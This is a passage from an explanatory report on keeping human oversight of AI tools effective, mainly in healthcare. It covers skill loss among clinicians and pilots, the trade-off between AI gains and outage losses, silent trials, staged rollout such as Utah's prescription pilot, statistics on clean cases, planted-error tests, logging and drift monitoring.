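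Neither developers nor users know enough alone. A loan officer knows that roadworks can ruin a bakery's year, but needs a developer to say whether the program could take account of that. If they never talk, the officer may override the same mistake every month without anyone correcting the program.

The theory is plausible, but Banks doesn't test it. Talking to colleagues will also help less if they have all taken advice from the same AI. Her account still suggests some duties that would fit under the AI Act's requirement to give overseers "support". A bank could set aside an hour a week for officers to discuss difficult refusals, let them report faults directly to the developers, and have them hear from applicants the program turned down.

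## Measuring and limiting the loss of human skill

The law can require an organisation to give an overseer authority and training, but she also has to stay good at work that the AI now does. *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), described this problem in industrial plants. Engineers automate a plant partly because they regard its operators as unreliable. They then leave the operators with whatever they couldn't automate, including taking over when the automatic system fails. Something is usually wrong with the plant at that point, so the operators need more skill than usual, but they have had less practice than those who ran the plant by hand every day.

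Bainbridge gives the example of adjusting an industrial plant to a new setting, which an experienced operator does smoothly with a few actions. An inexperienced operator overshoots and corrects, so the plant's output swings back and forth. An expert who has only monitored the plant for years may have become inexperienced again. If the output starts to swing, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged his correction. He may also have forgotten how the plant behaves, because people remember best what they use often.

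Former manual operators supervised the automated plants of the time, and Bainbridge reported a concern that later generations would not have the skills these plants relied on. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

### Losing a skill, never learning it, and learning it wrong

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) distinguishes three risks, and credits the distinction to Berzin and Topol. Deskilling is losing a skill one already had. Never-skilling is failing to acquire a skill because the AI does the work a beginner would have learned from. Mis-skilling is learning the AI's mistakes. For example, if a program often mistakes old scars for tumours, a trainee who works with it may learn to do the same.

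Deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling each need a different test. A clinic can look for deskilling by testing the same radiologists without AI, once before they start using it and again later. It has to look for never-skilling by comparing trainees who learned with the AI with trainees who learned without it. Never-skilling can also affect senior staff, since a doctor with thirty years' experience may still be a beginner at a disease she has seen only twice. The clinic can look for mis-skilling by checking whether people's unaided errors have come to resemble the AI's.

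Evidence on mis-skilling is the thinnest. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, ran a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading AI explanations made the students less accurate, and correct explanations brought no significant improvement. This is worrying for teachers, but it doesn't show that the students kept making the same mistakes after they stopped using the AI.

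### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using an AI program to mark possible growths in late 2021. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the introduction, the program was on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare unaided colonoscopies from the three months before with those from the three months after:

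| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, on days without the AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, on days with the AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. If they are right, even experts can get worse at unaided work within months.

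However, nobody randomly assigned doctors to use the AI or not, so something else may have changed between the two periods. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, lists the season and the mix of patients as possible explanations. The number of colonoscopies also rose, from 795 to 1,382, after Poland suspended its national bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that this extra work might explain the fall. The study has no data on how long doctors spent looking for growths, which might have shown whether they were hurrying.

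The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. The two centres with the highest rates beforehand had the largest falls, so part of the overall drop may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

Budzyń and colleagues anticipated some of these objections. After they adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the centres introduced the AI. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior" because of its size and because it appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors.

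The results on days with AI are a reason for doubt. In 20 earlier randomised trials, AI of this kind raised detection by about 8 percentage points. If the doctors had been as good as before, their detection rate with AI should have been around 36%, but it was 25.3%. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients would lower detection on both kinds of day, but so would a general loss of care among the doctors, and the figures can't show which explanation is right. Budzyń and colleagues conclude from them that AI may look better than it is in the many trials where the same doctors work both with and without it, because the doctors may have become worse without it.

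The effect on patients is also uncertain. Doctors found about six advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, per 100 colonoscopies in both periods. The study gives hospitals good reason to test their own doctors, but 6 points is a shaky estimate of how much skill those doctors will lose.

### Later evidence from clinics and offices

A prospective trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. It measured the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp (a growth of any kind) at least 5 millimetres across. The seven inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9% of colonoscopies before using AI, 39.5% while using it and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients and doctors, the rates before and after AI use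 did not differ significantly.

That result is reassuring but doesn't rule out a loss of skill. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.79 to 1.34, which means a detection rate of roughly 27% to 39%. The doctors were also beginners, so growing experience may have offset any skill they lost by relying on the AI, whereas the Polish doctors had little left to learn. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, calls the evidence inconsistent, with one study suggesting a loss and one trial finding neither loss nor gain.

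AI may even teach some skills. Oleksiw, Rex and colleagues (2026) report an improvement in judging a polyp's type by eye in *Upskilling of Optical Diagnosis Performance Over Time With Computer Assisted Diagnosis Use*. A computer-assisted diagnosis program gives its own diagnosis at once, so the doctor can compare it with hers on every polyp. A program that only marks where to look gives her less to learn from.

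Three months is a short time in which to lose a skill, and few studies have followed people for years. In *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Lenharo (2026) describes an exception involving accountants who had used automated software, though not AI, for more than a decade. When their firm took the software away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

### What airline pilots forget

People in aviation have worried about this problem for longer than people in medicine. In a 1971 study, researchers trained pilots to fly by instruments, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. They could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

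Airline pilots fly with automation that does much of the work. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged 17,844 hours of flying time, including 623 in the past year. Only two said they ever practised with all the automatic guidance switched off.

The pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly sound. When they flew the arrival without the autopilot or its guidance display, they left their assigned course once in 48 opportunities. They strayed from the assigned speed in 15% of cases, compared with 8% when the autopilot was flying.

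The pilots did worse on the tasks that required more thinking. They had to navigate without the flight computer, which normally tracks the aircraft's position and moves on to each new leg of the route. They could still tune the older navigation equipment, but four of the 16 failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after breaking off the landing. Only one pilot made no significant errors. Casner told Inside Science that pilots have to build a picture of where they are, rely on it and keep it up to date, which he called "flat-out intellectual work".

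The researchers also turned off the system that warns of faulty instruments, then made some instruments fail. When one altimeter lagged, every pilot said something was wrong, but five didn't check the other altimeters and strayed from their altitude. In the hardest test, the researchers blocked the sensors so that every airspeed reading was wrong. Fifteen of the 16 pilots slowed down until the stall warning went off, a sign that the wings were close to losing lift. Half the pilots set it off at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

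Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suspect that these pilots had stopped following the flight while the computer handled it, and so missed the practice that watching can provide. Weaker skills could also explain the wandering, if less capable pilots find it harder to concentrate.

The study has no earlier test of the same pilots, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. All of them had considerable training in basic instrument flying and navigation, but they may never have been much better at diagnosing strange faults. A real colleague would also offer advice, but the co-pilot in the simulator had instructions not to.

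On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot switched itself off. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. Valid airspeed readings returned within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

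The crash seems to be a case of never-skilling rather than deskilling, as commentators often describe it. French investigators found that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to deal with unreliable airspeed there. The autopilot had always flown that part of the route, and the crew had to do it themselves for the first time in the dark with faulty instruments. The design of the aircraft's stall warning made this harder, because the warning stopped when the measured speed became very low and started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

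### Students who learn with an AI

For students, the way an AI helps seems to matter a great deal. Bihorac describes a 2026 trial by Fan and colleagues with fourth-year medical students in China. Some students could ask an AI for answers. Others used an AI that asked them to explain their reasoning and gave no answers, and a further group worked without AI. A week after the researchers withdrew the tools, the students diagnosed one difficult case by themselves:

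| How the students had practised | Right diagnosis a week later |
|---|---|
| With an AI that only asked questions | 24.6% |
| With an AI that gave answers on request | 14.4% |
| Without AI | 9% |

These figures do not support banning AI in medical schools to protect students' skills, since the students who worked without AI did worst. The AI that gave answers seems to have done no harm compared with having no AI, but the students who used it missed most of the benefit they could have gained from an AI that asked questions. However, the result rests on a single case, and the analysis covers only 389 of the 496 students who entered the trial. The comparison would be misleading if weaker students were more likely to drop out of one group than another.

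*Tool and Tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) also found that AI can help beginners learn. In a field experiment on diagnosing lung cancer, medical students who had used AI during training did better afterwards.

Programmers in a trial by Anthropic learned less when they used AI. Lenharo reports that 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant, and then took a quiz on what they had learned. Those who used the assistant scored 50%, and the others scored 67%. The gap was especially wide on questions about finding errors in code. Finding errors is the skill a programmer most needs when supervising an AI, so someone who learns the job with an assistant may be poorly prepared to check its work. However, the trial tested people right after one short task, and an engineer who wants to understand her code can ask an assistant to explain it.

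### When the gain outweighs the loss

An organisation can accept some loss of skill if the AI prevents more errors than the loss causes. Suppose a hospital's doctors make the wrong decision in 8% of cases. With an AI, they are wrong in 5%, and the AI is available 98% of the time. After a few years of using it, the doctors are wrong in 14% of cases when they have to work without it.

The gain while the AI is working is 0.98 × (8 − 5) = 2.94 percentage points. The loss while it isn't working is 0.02 × (14 − 8) = 0.12 points. In 100,000 decisions, the hospital avoids 2,940 errors and adds 120, so its overall error rate falls from 8% to about 5.2%. Even if the doctors were wrong every time the AI wasn't working, the loss would be 1.84 points, which is still less than the gain.

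The result depends much more on how often the AI is available. With the same error rates, the AI does more good than harm only if it is working in more than two-thirds of cases. The Polish centres used it in 53% of colonoscopies. Their overall adenoma detection rate, with and without AI, was 24.0% after the introduction, compared with 28.4% before. If the AI caused the whole fall, introducing it did more harm than good. Using an AI for about half of cases may therefore be the worst choice for skill, because people come to depend on it but often have to work without it.

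The calculation also assumes that the 5% error rate stays the same as the doctors lose skill. That is reasonable if the AI reaches 5% by itself. But suppose that the AI alone is wrong in 10% of cases, and that the hospital gets down to 5% because the doctors catch half of its errors. (To keep things simple, assume that they never spoil a right answer.) If they catch fewer errors as their skill declines, the overall error rate rises quickly:

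| Share of the AI's errors that doctors catch | Error rate while the AI works | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 5.2% |
| 25% | 7.5% | 7.6% |
| 10% | 9% | 9.1% |

Without AI, the doctors were wrong in 8% of cases, so the hospital is worse off than it was without AI once they catch fewer than about 21% of the AI's errors. The lost skill now matters in 98% of cases instead of 2%. The loss is also harder to notice, because nothing draws attention to an error that a doctor would have caught five years ago, whereas everyone knows when the AI is down.

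Average error rates can also mislead if an outage affects everyone at once. Suppose the hospital makes 1,000 decisions a day, and senior staff can correct up to 100 errors a day before they harm a patient. Doctors made 80 errors a day before the AI and make 50 with it, and senior staff correct them all in both cases. During an outage, doctors make 140 errors a day, so 40 patients a day are harmed. If outages fill 2% of the year, or about seven days, roughly 290 patients a year are harmed where none were before, although the average error rate has fallen.

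Many hospitals have a limited reserve of experienced staff, spare beds or time, though no real hospital corrects every error up to a fixed limit. Outages use up that reserve fastest when they last for days or come during another emergency. If neighbouring hospitals rely on the same supplier, they will be short of help at the same time and can't take the extra patients.

### Measuring the loss

To use its own figures in this calculation, a hospital needs to know how well its staff work without the AI, and it should start measuring before the AI arrives. Collecting enough data from routine work takes a long time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the one in Poland, a centre would need about 800 unaided colonoscopies from before the AI was introduced and another 800 from afterwards. The 19 Polish doctors averaged 76 each across both periods, far too few to tell whether any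 one of them had got worse.

For work such as reading scans, a hospital can test skill using old cases with known outcomes. It could give each radiologist 100 of them before the AI arrives and an equally difficult set every six months afterwards. If it introduces the AI in one department at a time, the departments still waiting show how much scores change for other reasons. A test set can include a higher proportion of cancers than routine work does, so it needs fewer cases. But people tend to take more care in a test, so it may not reveal the loss of motivation and focus that the Polish researchers suspected. Unannounced test cases in the ordinary queue would detect it better.

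Asking people whether they have lost skill isn't enough. In a survey that Lenharo cites, 77% of American physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing their skills by relying on AI, but a doctor who never works without the AI has little way of knowing whether her own skills have declined.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Yuichi Mori, a researcher on the Polish study, told Lenharo that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now". Hospitals are adopting safeguards anyway, as Diaz (2026) reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*. Some of these look more promising than others, based on the available evidence.

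**Sessions without AI** are the most obvious remedy. Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift. But the Polish doctors worked without AI in nearly half of their colonoscopies, and their detection rate still fell. If the AI caused the drop, time without it is not enough to preserve skill, perhaps because people wait for the AI to come back instead of practising.

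Such sessions also deprive real patients of the AI's help. In the hospital above, the doctors' loss of skill raises the overall error rate by 0.12 points, while handling a case without the AI raises the risk of error in that case by 3 points. Even if AI-free sessions preserved the doctors' skill completely, they would cause more errors than they prevented if they took up more than about 4% of cases. The hospital could avoid this by having doctors practise on old cases. It could justify more sessions if the doctors also have to catch the AI's errors, because their skill is then worth much more.

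**Giving one's own answer first** lets the doctor practise while the patient still gets the benefit of the AI. The cognitive forcing experiments described earlier tested this as a way to catch errors, with disappointing results, but did not measure whether it preserves skill. It may preserve skill because the doctor practises on every case and soon sees where she and the AI differ. In *Chest auscultation*, Melbye, Rudebeck and Pasterkamp (2026) recommend this kind of comparison, as an untested opinion, for doctors who use AI stethoscopes, which classify heart and lung sounds. Comparing answers could also encourage mis-skilling if the doctor treats the AI's answer as the truth, so she should learn the patient's actual outcome where possible.

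**An AI that asks questions before it answers** has the best direct evidence, which comes from the Chinese trial. But that trial studied students, and experienced doctors may find the questions tiresome. A hospital could turn them on for trainees, and for senior doctors when they face a disease they rarely see.

**Simulator drills** let people practise rare emergencies without danger. Bainbridge thought a simple simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a plant, but that fast, accurate reactions needed a realistic one. She also pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training should teach general ways of working out what is wrong. Casner and colleagues' results support her, since pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in regular training did no better in the failure tests than those who didn't. The study had only 16 pilots and could have missed a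 benefit, but the researchers suggest that airlines are rehearsing a few familiar failures without teaching pilots to deal with unfamiliar ones. Drills for staff who work with an AI could use a different fault each time, without telling staff beforehand whether anything is wrong.

**Minimum caseloads** require people to do a certain amount of work to stay qualified. Under similar rules in aviation, pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility, but after six months they may no longer fly by instruments, which demands more thinking. This matches the 1971 finding about which skills fade first. However, the pilots in the 747 simulator flew hundreds of hours a year and still struggled, because automation had done the navigating for them. The Polish doctors' caseload had also risen. A minimum caseload should therefore count only the cases in which the person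 did the thinking.

None of these remedies has been tested in a long trial. Until one has, it makes sense to combine those that take little time or money. Radiologists could record their own answer on a random tenth of scans before seeing the AI's, and take an unannounced drill on old cases twice a year. Recording their own answers would keep them practising on current patients, and the drills would show whether that practice is preserving their skill.

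### When to let a skill go

Trying to preserve every skill would waste time that staff could spend on patients. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and health executive, gives an example in Tanner's *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (2026). He used to worry that younger surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

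His example is encouraging, but it also shows the risk of giving up a skill too early. Until the technology improved, some patients still needed a surgeon who could operate the old way. A hospital should give up a skill once it has a replacement for emergencies, not because it expects one in ten years.

Letting staff lose a skill is reasonable if they don't need it to check the AI and the work can stop safely when the AI fails. Bainbridge made the second point about industrial plants. If shutting down is simple and cheap, a plant can do it automatically, and nobody needs the skill to intervene. An aircraft in flight can't simply stop. A clinic whose polyp detector breaks can usually postpone routine colonoscopies for a few days, but an emergency department has to treat whoever arrives.

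The value of the skill also matters. Doctors listen for crackling sounds in the lungs as a sign of pneumonia. In one study that Melbye and colleagues cite, doctors heard crackles in 59% of coughing patients who had pneumonia and 7% of those who didn't. Because pneumonia was rare in that group, only about 30% of the patients with crackles had it. A clinic with X-rays and blood tests would lose fairly little if its doctors became worse at hearing crackles. Doctors' skill with stethoscopes was already declining before AI, as scans replaced stethoscopes.

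But a stethoscope also lets a doctor recognise a collapsed lung within seconds in a noisy emergency room, when there may be no time for a scan or no internet connection for the AI. A hospital could therefore stop drilling doctors on faint murmurs and keep testing them on the few sounds that call for immediate action.

Even when most staff no longer need a skill, some people usually still do. Science Media Centre (2025) quotes an expert on colonoscopy who warns that a biased AI could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale if nobody supervised it, while acknowledging that some might not care about lost skill if the AI finds more cancer. Developers also need experts to label the heart and lung sounds that their programs learn from. A few specialists who regularly work without the AI could supervise it, label the sounds, and train others if the AI has to be withdrawn. They would be too few to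 replace it in a sudden outage, so a hospital that can't safely stop work still has to maintain the skill among its ordinary staff.

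## Testing the arrangement and changing it

A division of work between people and an AI can look right on paper and still fail in a particular hospital, or work for a year and fail after a software update. An organisation can limit the damage by giving the AI authority in steps:

1. Run the AI silently beside current practice.
2. Let some staff use it and compare their results with everyone else's.
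3. Release it in stages, with less checking at each stage.
4. Keep monitoring it in routine use.

Before the first step, the organisation should write down which results will increase the AI's authority and which will reduce it. An organisation that chooses its criteria after seeing the results will be tempted to choose ones the AI has already met. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) proposes a similar sequence, in which each move to a new phase would need acceptance criteria set beforehand, a named clinician and a named engineer in charge, a way to reverse the move, and a record of the remaining risks.

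### Running the AI silently

In a silent trial, like the British one on chest X-rays, the staff treating the patients don't see the AI's output. *STEP* (2026), which presents software for such trials in pathology, recommends keeping the AI program unchanged throughout the trial so that the results apply to a single version.

Testing on live cases exposes problems that old records hide. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) points out that a program may rely on test results that don't exist until a doctor has suspected the disease and ordered the test. Old records contain those results, so the program seems to warn doctors early when it really depends on their suspicion. *RISED* (2026) lists other weaknesses to look for. The output may change when a hospital codes the same information differently, a good average may conceal poor results for some groups of patients,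 and performance may depend heavily on the exact threshold. The paper's standard example of inadequate testing is the sepsis program from Epic, a maker of health-record software. In 2021 researchers in Michigan found that the program, which hundreds of hospitals were using, had missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

Many silent trials check too little. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 trials, most of which reported technical scores. Far fewer compared the AI's output with what was actually wrong with the patients. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) notes that these trials have no formal guidelines. At a minimum, experts should determine the correct answer for a random sample of cases, including cases where the AI and the staff agreed, because both may have been wrong.

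A silent trial can't show how people will respond to the AI or whether they will find it usable. When the Nairobi clinics switched on AI Consult, many officers found that its feedback came too late because their systems were slow, a problem that earlier testing had missed. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes another use for silent running. The clinics kept the tool running unseen for officers in the comparison group, so the researchers knew which alerts those officers would have received.

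### A trial with a comparison group

Rambam, a hospital in Haifa, uses an AI system called Shaked to suggest diagnoses and treatments in its emergency department. According to Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026), Shaked's developers say it has cut the time needed to admit patients by an hour and the wait for specialist consultations by 25 minutes.

A four-week trial in *Nature Medicine* found no clear gain of this kind. It followed 1,138 patients in two parallel emergency units, only one of which had the AI. Yesil (2026) reports in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* that the length of stay was 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter with the AI, but that difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.077). The developers' figures cover a different period and different measures, so both accounts may be accurate. But without a comparison group,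 a hospital can't tell whether a shorter wait came from the AI, extra staff or a quiet month.

Two units are too few to separate the effect of the AI from other differences between them. A hospital can instead assign individual clinicians at random, as the Nairobi trial did, or introduce the AI in one unit after another in random order (a stepped-wedge design).

The necessary size of a trial depends mostly on how small an effect it has to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between two error rates that average *p*, each group needs about

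16*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*<sup>2</sup>

cases. If a hospital hopes to cut errors from 10% to 7%, *p* is 0.085 and *d* is 0.03, so each group needs about 1,400 patients. Detecting half that improvement would take about four times as many. A trial that assigns whole wards needs more still, because patients in the same ward tend to have similar results.

### Releasing it in stages

Utah is testing staged release on prescriptions. Since January 2026, a service called Doctronic has let people there renew about 190 common medicines for $4 by answering an AI's questions. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes three stages. Doctors check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes to the pharmacy, and they check the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the AI works alone unless its own rules tell it to call a clinician. (Some accounts describe the second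 stage as a check on 10% of cases.)

The pilot's agreement rate depends on how agreement is defined. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. A second doctor reviewed the others, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The company's public claim of 97% agreement with doctors seems to be based on the second figure. Both figures are below the written targets for Legion, another company in the state's programme. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion must reach more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

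Doctors also disagree with each other, so Utah asks companies, in its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, to publish the AI's disagreement rate next to the rate at which human reviewers disagree with each other. If two doctors disagree on 8% of renewals, an AI that disagrees with them on 9% is unremarkable.

An AI can also pass a target of this kind by luck. Agreement above 98% on 250 requests allows at most four disagreements, so an AI whose true disagreement rate is 3% would pass about one time in eight.

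Utah's draft law of November 2026 would not count checking a sample, or checking after the output has reached the patient, as "meaningful review". Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) lists three more kinds of review that would not count: confirming only that the system ran, letting the output go ahead unless a clinician stops it, and review by someone with too many cases, too little time or too little information. Later checks can measure how often the AI is wrong, but they can't protect the patient whose case is being checked, so the hospital needs good evidence before it relies on them alone.

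### How many clean cases are enough?

Suppose an AI has handled 250 cases without a harmful error. If its true rate of harmful errors is *p*, the chance of *n* clean cases in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

*p* = 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. With no harmful errors in *n* cases, 3/*n* is the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the true rate:

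| Clean cases | The true rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1 in 83 |
| 1,250 | 1 in 417 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Even with a perfect record in both of Utah's checked stages, the rate of harmful errors in that group of medicines could therefore still be as high as about 1 in 400 renewals. Whether that is good enough depends on the medicine. If one harmful error occurs, an organisation needs about 4,700 cases instead of 3,000 to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

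The Shaked trial found no adverse events. Even if all 1,138 patients had been in the unit with the AI, the true rate could have been as high as 2.6 per 1,000. Only some of them were, so the upper limit is higher than that.

The rule assumes that someone would have noticed any harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked before accepting a report of no events. If reviewers notice only half of all harmful errors, 3,000 clean cases show only that the rate is below about 1 in 500. The cases also have to resemble future ones, so 3,000 summer cases are weak evidence of safety during a winter flu outbreak.

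Some harm would happen without the AI, so zero harm is not always a fair target. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* tested a painkiller in 1,250 patients, enough to put the rate of liver problems below 2.4 per 1,000 if none appeared. But its researchers expected a few such problems in these patients even without the drug, so they added a comparison group. A hospital should also use a comparison group when it measures deaths or complications.

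### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An accurate AI makes few mistakes, so an organisation may have to plant some to find out how many its reviewers catch. Airports test baggage screeners this way. Software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener whether she caught it.

If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. The hospital can rule out a rate of 50%, but it can't tell whether they miss one error in three or one in nine. Narrowing the range to about five points either way would take about 250 planted errors. Few individual reviewers will ever see that many, so hospitals should use these tests mostly to judge the procedure and the team.

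The results mean little if the planted errors are easy to spot. The AI's own past mistakes make better tests than invented ones. Planted errors should also be rare, since people look harder when they expect to find something. The hospital should mix in correct outputs that look odd, to see how many reviewers wrongly overrule. It must also stop every planted error before it reaches a patient, including those the reviewer approves. In an emergency, even a brief false result could delay treatment, so the hospital should run those tests in a simulator.

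### What to log

The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, but it's hard to interpret. Here are two hypothetical clinics in which reviewers override 2% of 1,000 answers:

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers from the AI | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong answers the reviewer corrects | 16 | 16 |
| Right answers the reviewer spoils | 4 | 4 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Errors that remain | 8 | 88 |

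Clinic A has a good AI and a careful reviewer, while Clinic B has a reviewer who does almost nothing. Each clinic can find out which situation it is in by having experts check a random sample of 100 answers that its reviewer accepted. The experts would probably find one error or none in Clinic A, and eight or nine in Clinic B.

A useful log therefore records whether each override was right, once the outcome is known or a second expert has reviewed it. In Utah, the second doctor disagreed with most of the first doctors' requests for more information. If the company had counted each request as an AI error, it would have overstated the AI's error rate. The doctors also judged 31% of the AI's refusals to renew "overly cautious", a kind of mistake that a log of approvals alone would miss.

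Review times can help identify approvals made too quickly for anyone to have read the case. A long review time is weaker evidence that someone did read it, because the reviewer may have been doing something else.

The log should also show how use changes during a shift. In the Shaked trial, doctors' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks, though experts had judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate. The odds that a doctor would open the tool fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%). At that rate, a doctor who opens it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for 29% after four hours and 10% after eight.

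Yesil blames fatigue, which is plausible, but late in a shift doctors may also have fewer new patients or already know what the tool would tell them. Their odds of using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations, so they seem to have used it where they thought it was worth the effort. Whatever the reason, a hospital can't count on an optional tool as a safeguard at the end of a night shift. If the check matters at that hour, it should run automatically and interrupt only for serious problems.

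People may also start using a tool for different tasks, so an AI approved for one role may end up in another. *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine* found that over two months, clinicians' reported use moved from clinical reasoning towards paperwork and summaries.

Staff complaints are not enough to reveal any of this. In *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records*, Griot et al. found that clinicians sent less feedback once the AI moved from a pilot to routine use. They recommend automated monitoring alongside clinician feedback.

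### When the cases or the model change

Drift is a change in the cases, or in how the data relate to the correct answers, that can make a once-accurate AI unreliable. For example, a hospital may buy a new scanner, or a new strain of a disease may cause different symptoms. The surest way to detect harmful drift is to compare the AI's answers with the correct ones, but that can take months. The hospital can get an earlier warning by monitoring the inputs (patients' ages, missing data, image quality) and the share of cases the AI flags.

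Suppose the AI normally flags 12% of 500 scans a week. If nothing changes, the weekly share will nearly always fall between about 7.6% and 16.4%, so a week at 19% needs investigating. A slow change may never cross these limits, so the hospital can also keep a running total to catch it. If reviewers normally override 5% of the AI's answers, the hospital adds each week's override rate minus 6% to the total, resets the total to zero whenever it goes negative, and investigates when it reaches 6 points. If overrides rise to 7.5%, the total grows by 1.5 points a week and reaches 6 after four weeks, though no single week looks unusual. This method would suit a gradual failure like the one in the heart-sound experiment, but it won't work if the reviewers have stopped checking the AI's answers.

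Earlier tests can become out of date when the AI changes. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that suppliers release new versions of language models, and organisations change the instructions they give the models and the documents the models draw on. For example, Doctronic's founders said they could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after doctors found it too cautious. That might help patients, but the 91% agreement was measured on the more cautious version.

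An update is also a reason to reconsider whether the AI should assist, augment or replace people. Reviewers who improved the old version's results may make the new version's worse, and they may catch a different share of errors than they did in the last planted-error test.

The hospital can test a new version by running it silently beside the old one. Suppose the two give yes-or-no answers on 2,000 cases and differ on 60. Experts need to examine only those 60 to see which version is more accurate. If the new version is right in 40 and the old one in 20, the new version makes 20 fewer errors, a gap that chance would rarely produce. The experts should still examine the 20 new errors closely, since one could be worse than all 40 that the new version corrected.

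All this requires knowing which version of the AI is running, but published studies often don't report it. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found that only 27% of 131 studies of AI for eye images did. Utah's draft law would require hospitals to record the version of every AI tool and who is told when the tool fails. Frequent updates also make testing harder. At 100 cases a day, it takes a month to collect 3,000 clean cases, so an AI that changes every two weeks will never reach a bound of 1 in 1,000 under the simple rule.

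### Preparing for an outage

When the AI stops, its work goes back to people. If it normally decides 60% of cases alone and staff handle the other 40%, the staff's workload rises to two and a half times its normal level, and they have to work without help. The hospital should decide beforehand which cases can wait, whom to call in and which simple rule to use for sorting the rest. It should also keep these instructions somewhere that doesn't depend on the same network as the AI.

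A slow AI may be more dangerous than one that has stopped working, because people keep waiting for it. A time limit solves this by sending the case to a person if no answer arrives within a set period, such as five minutes. The hospital should test the plan by switching the AI off on a quiet day with extra staff present. After a failure, people also have to check the cases that the AI received while it was failing.

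### A worked example: stroke triage

Most strokes happen when a clot blocks an artery in the brain. If the artery is large, a specialist can often pull the clot out through a thin tube, but delay makes a good recovery less likely. Suppose a hospital scans 2,000 patients a year for suspected stroke, and 200 of them have a blocked large artery. The specialists who remove clots work in another city. An AI program can read each scan in three minutes, while the on-call radiologist takes 25. These numbers are illustrative.

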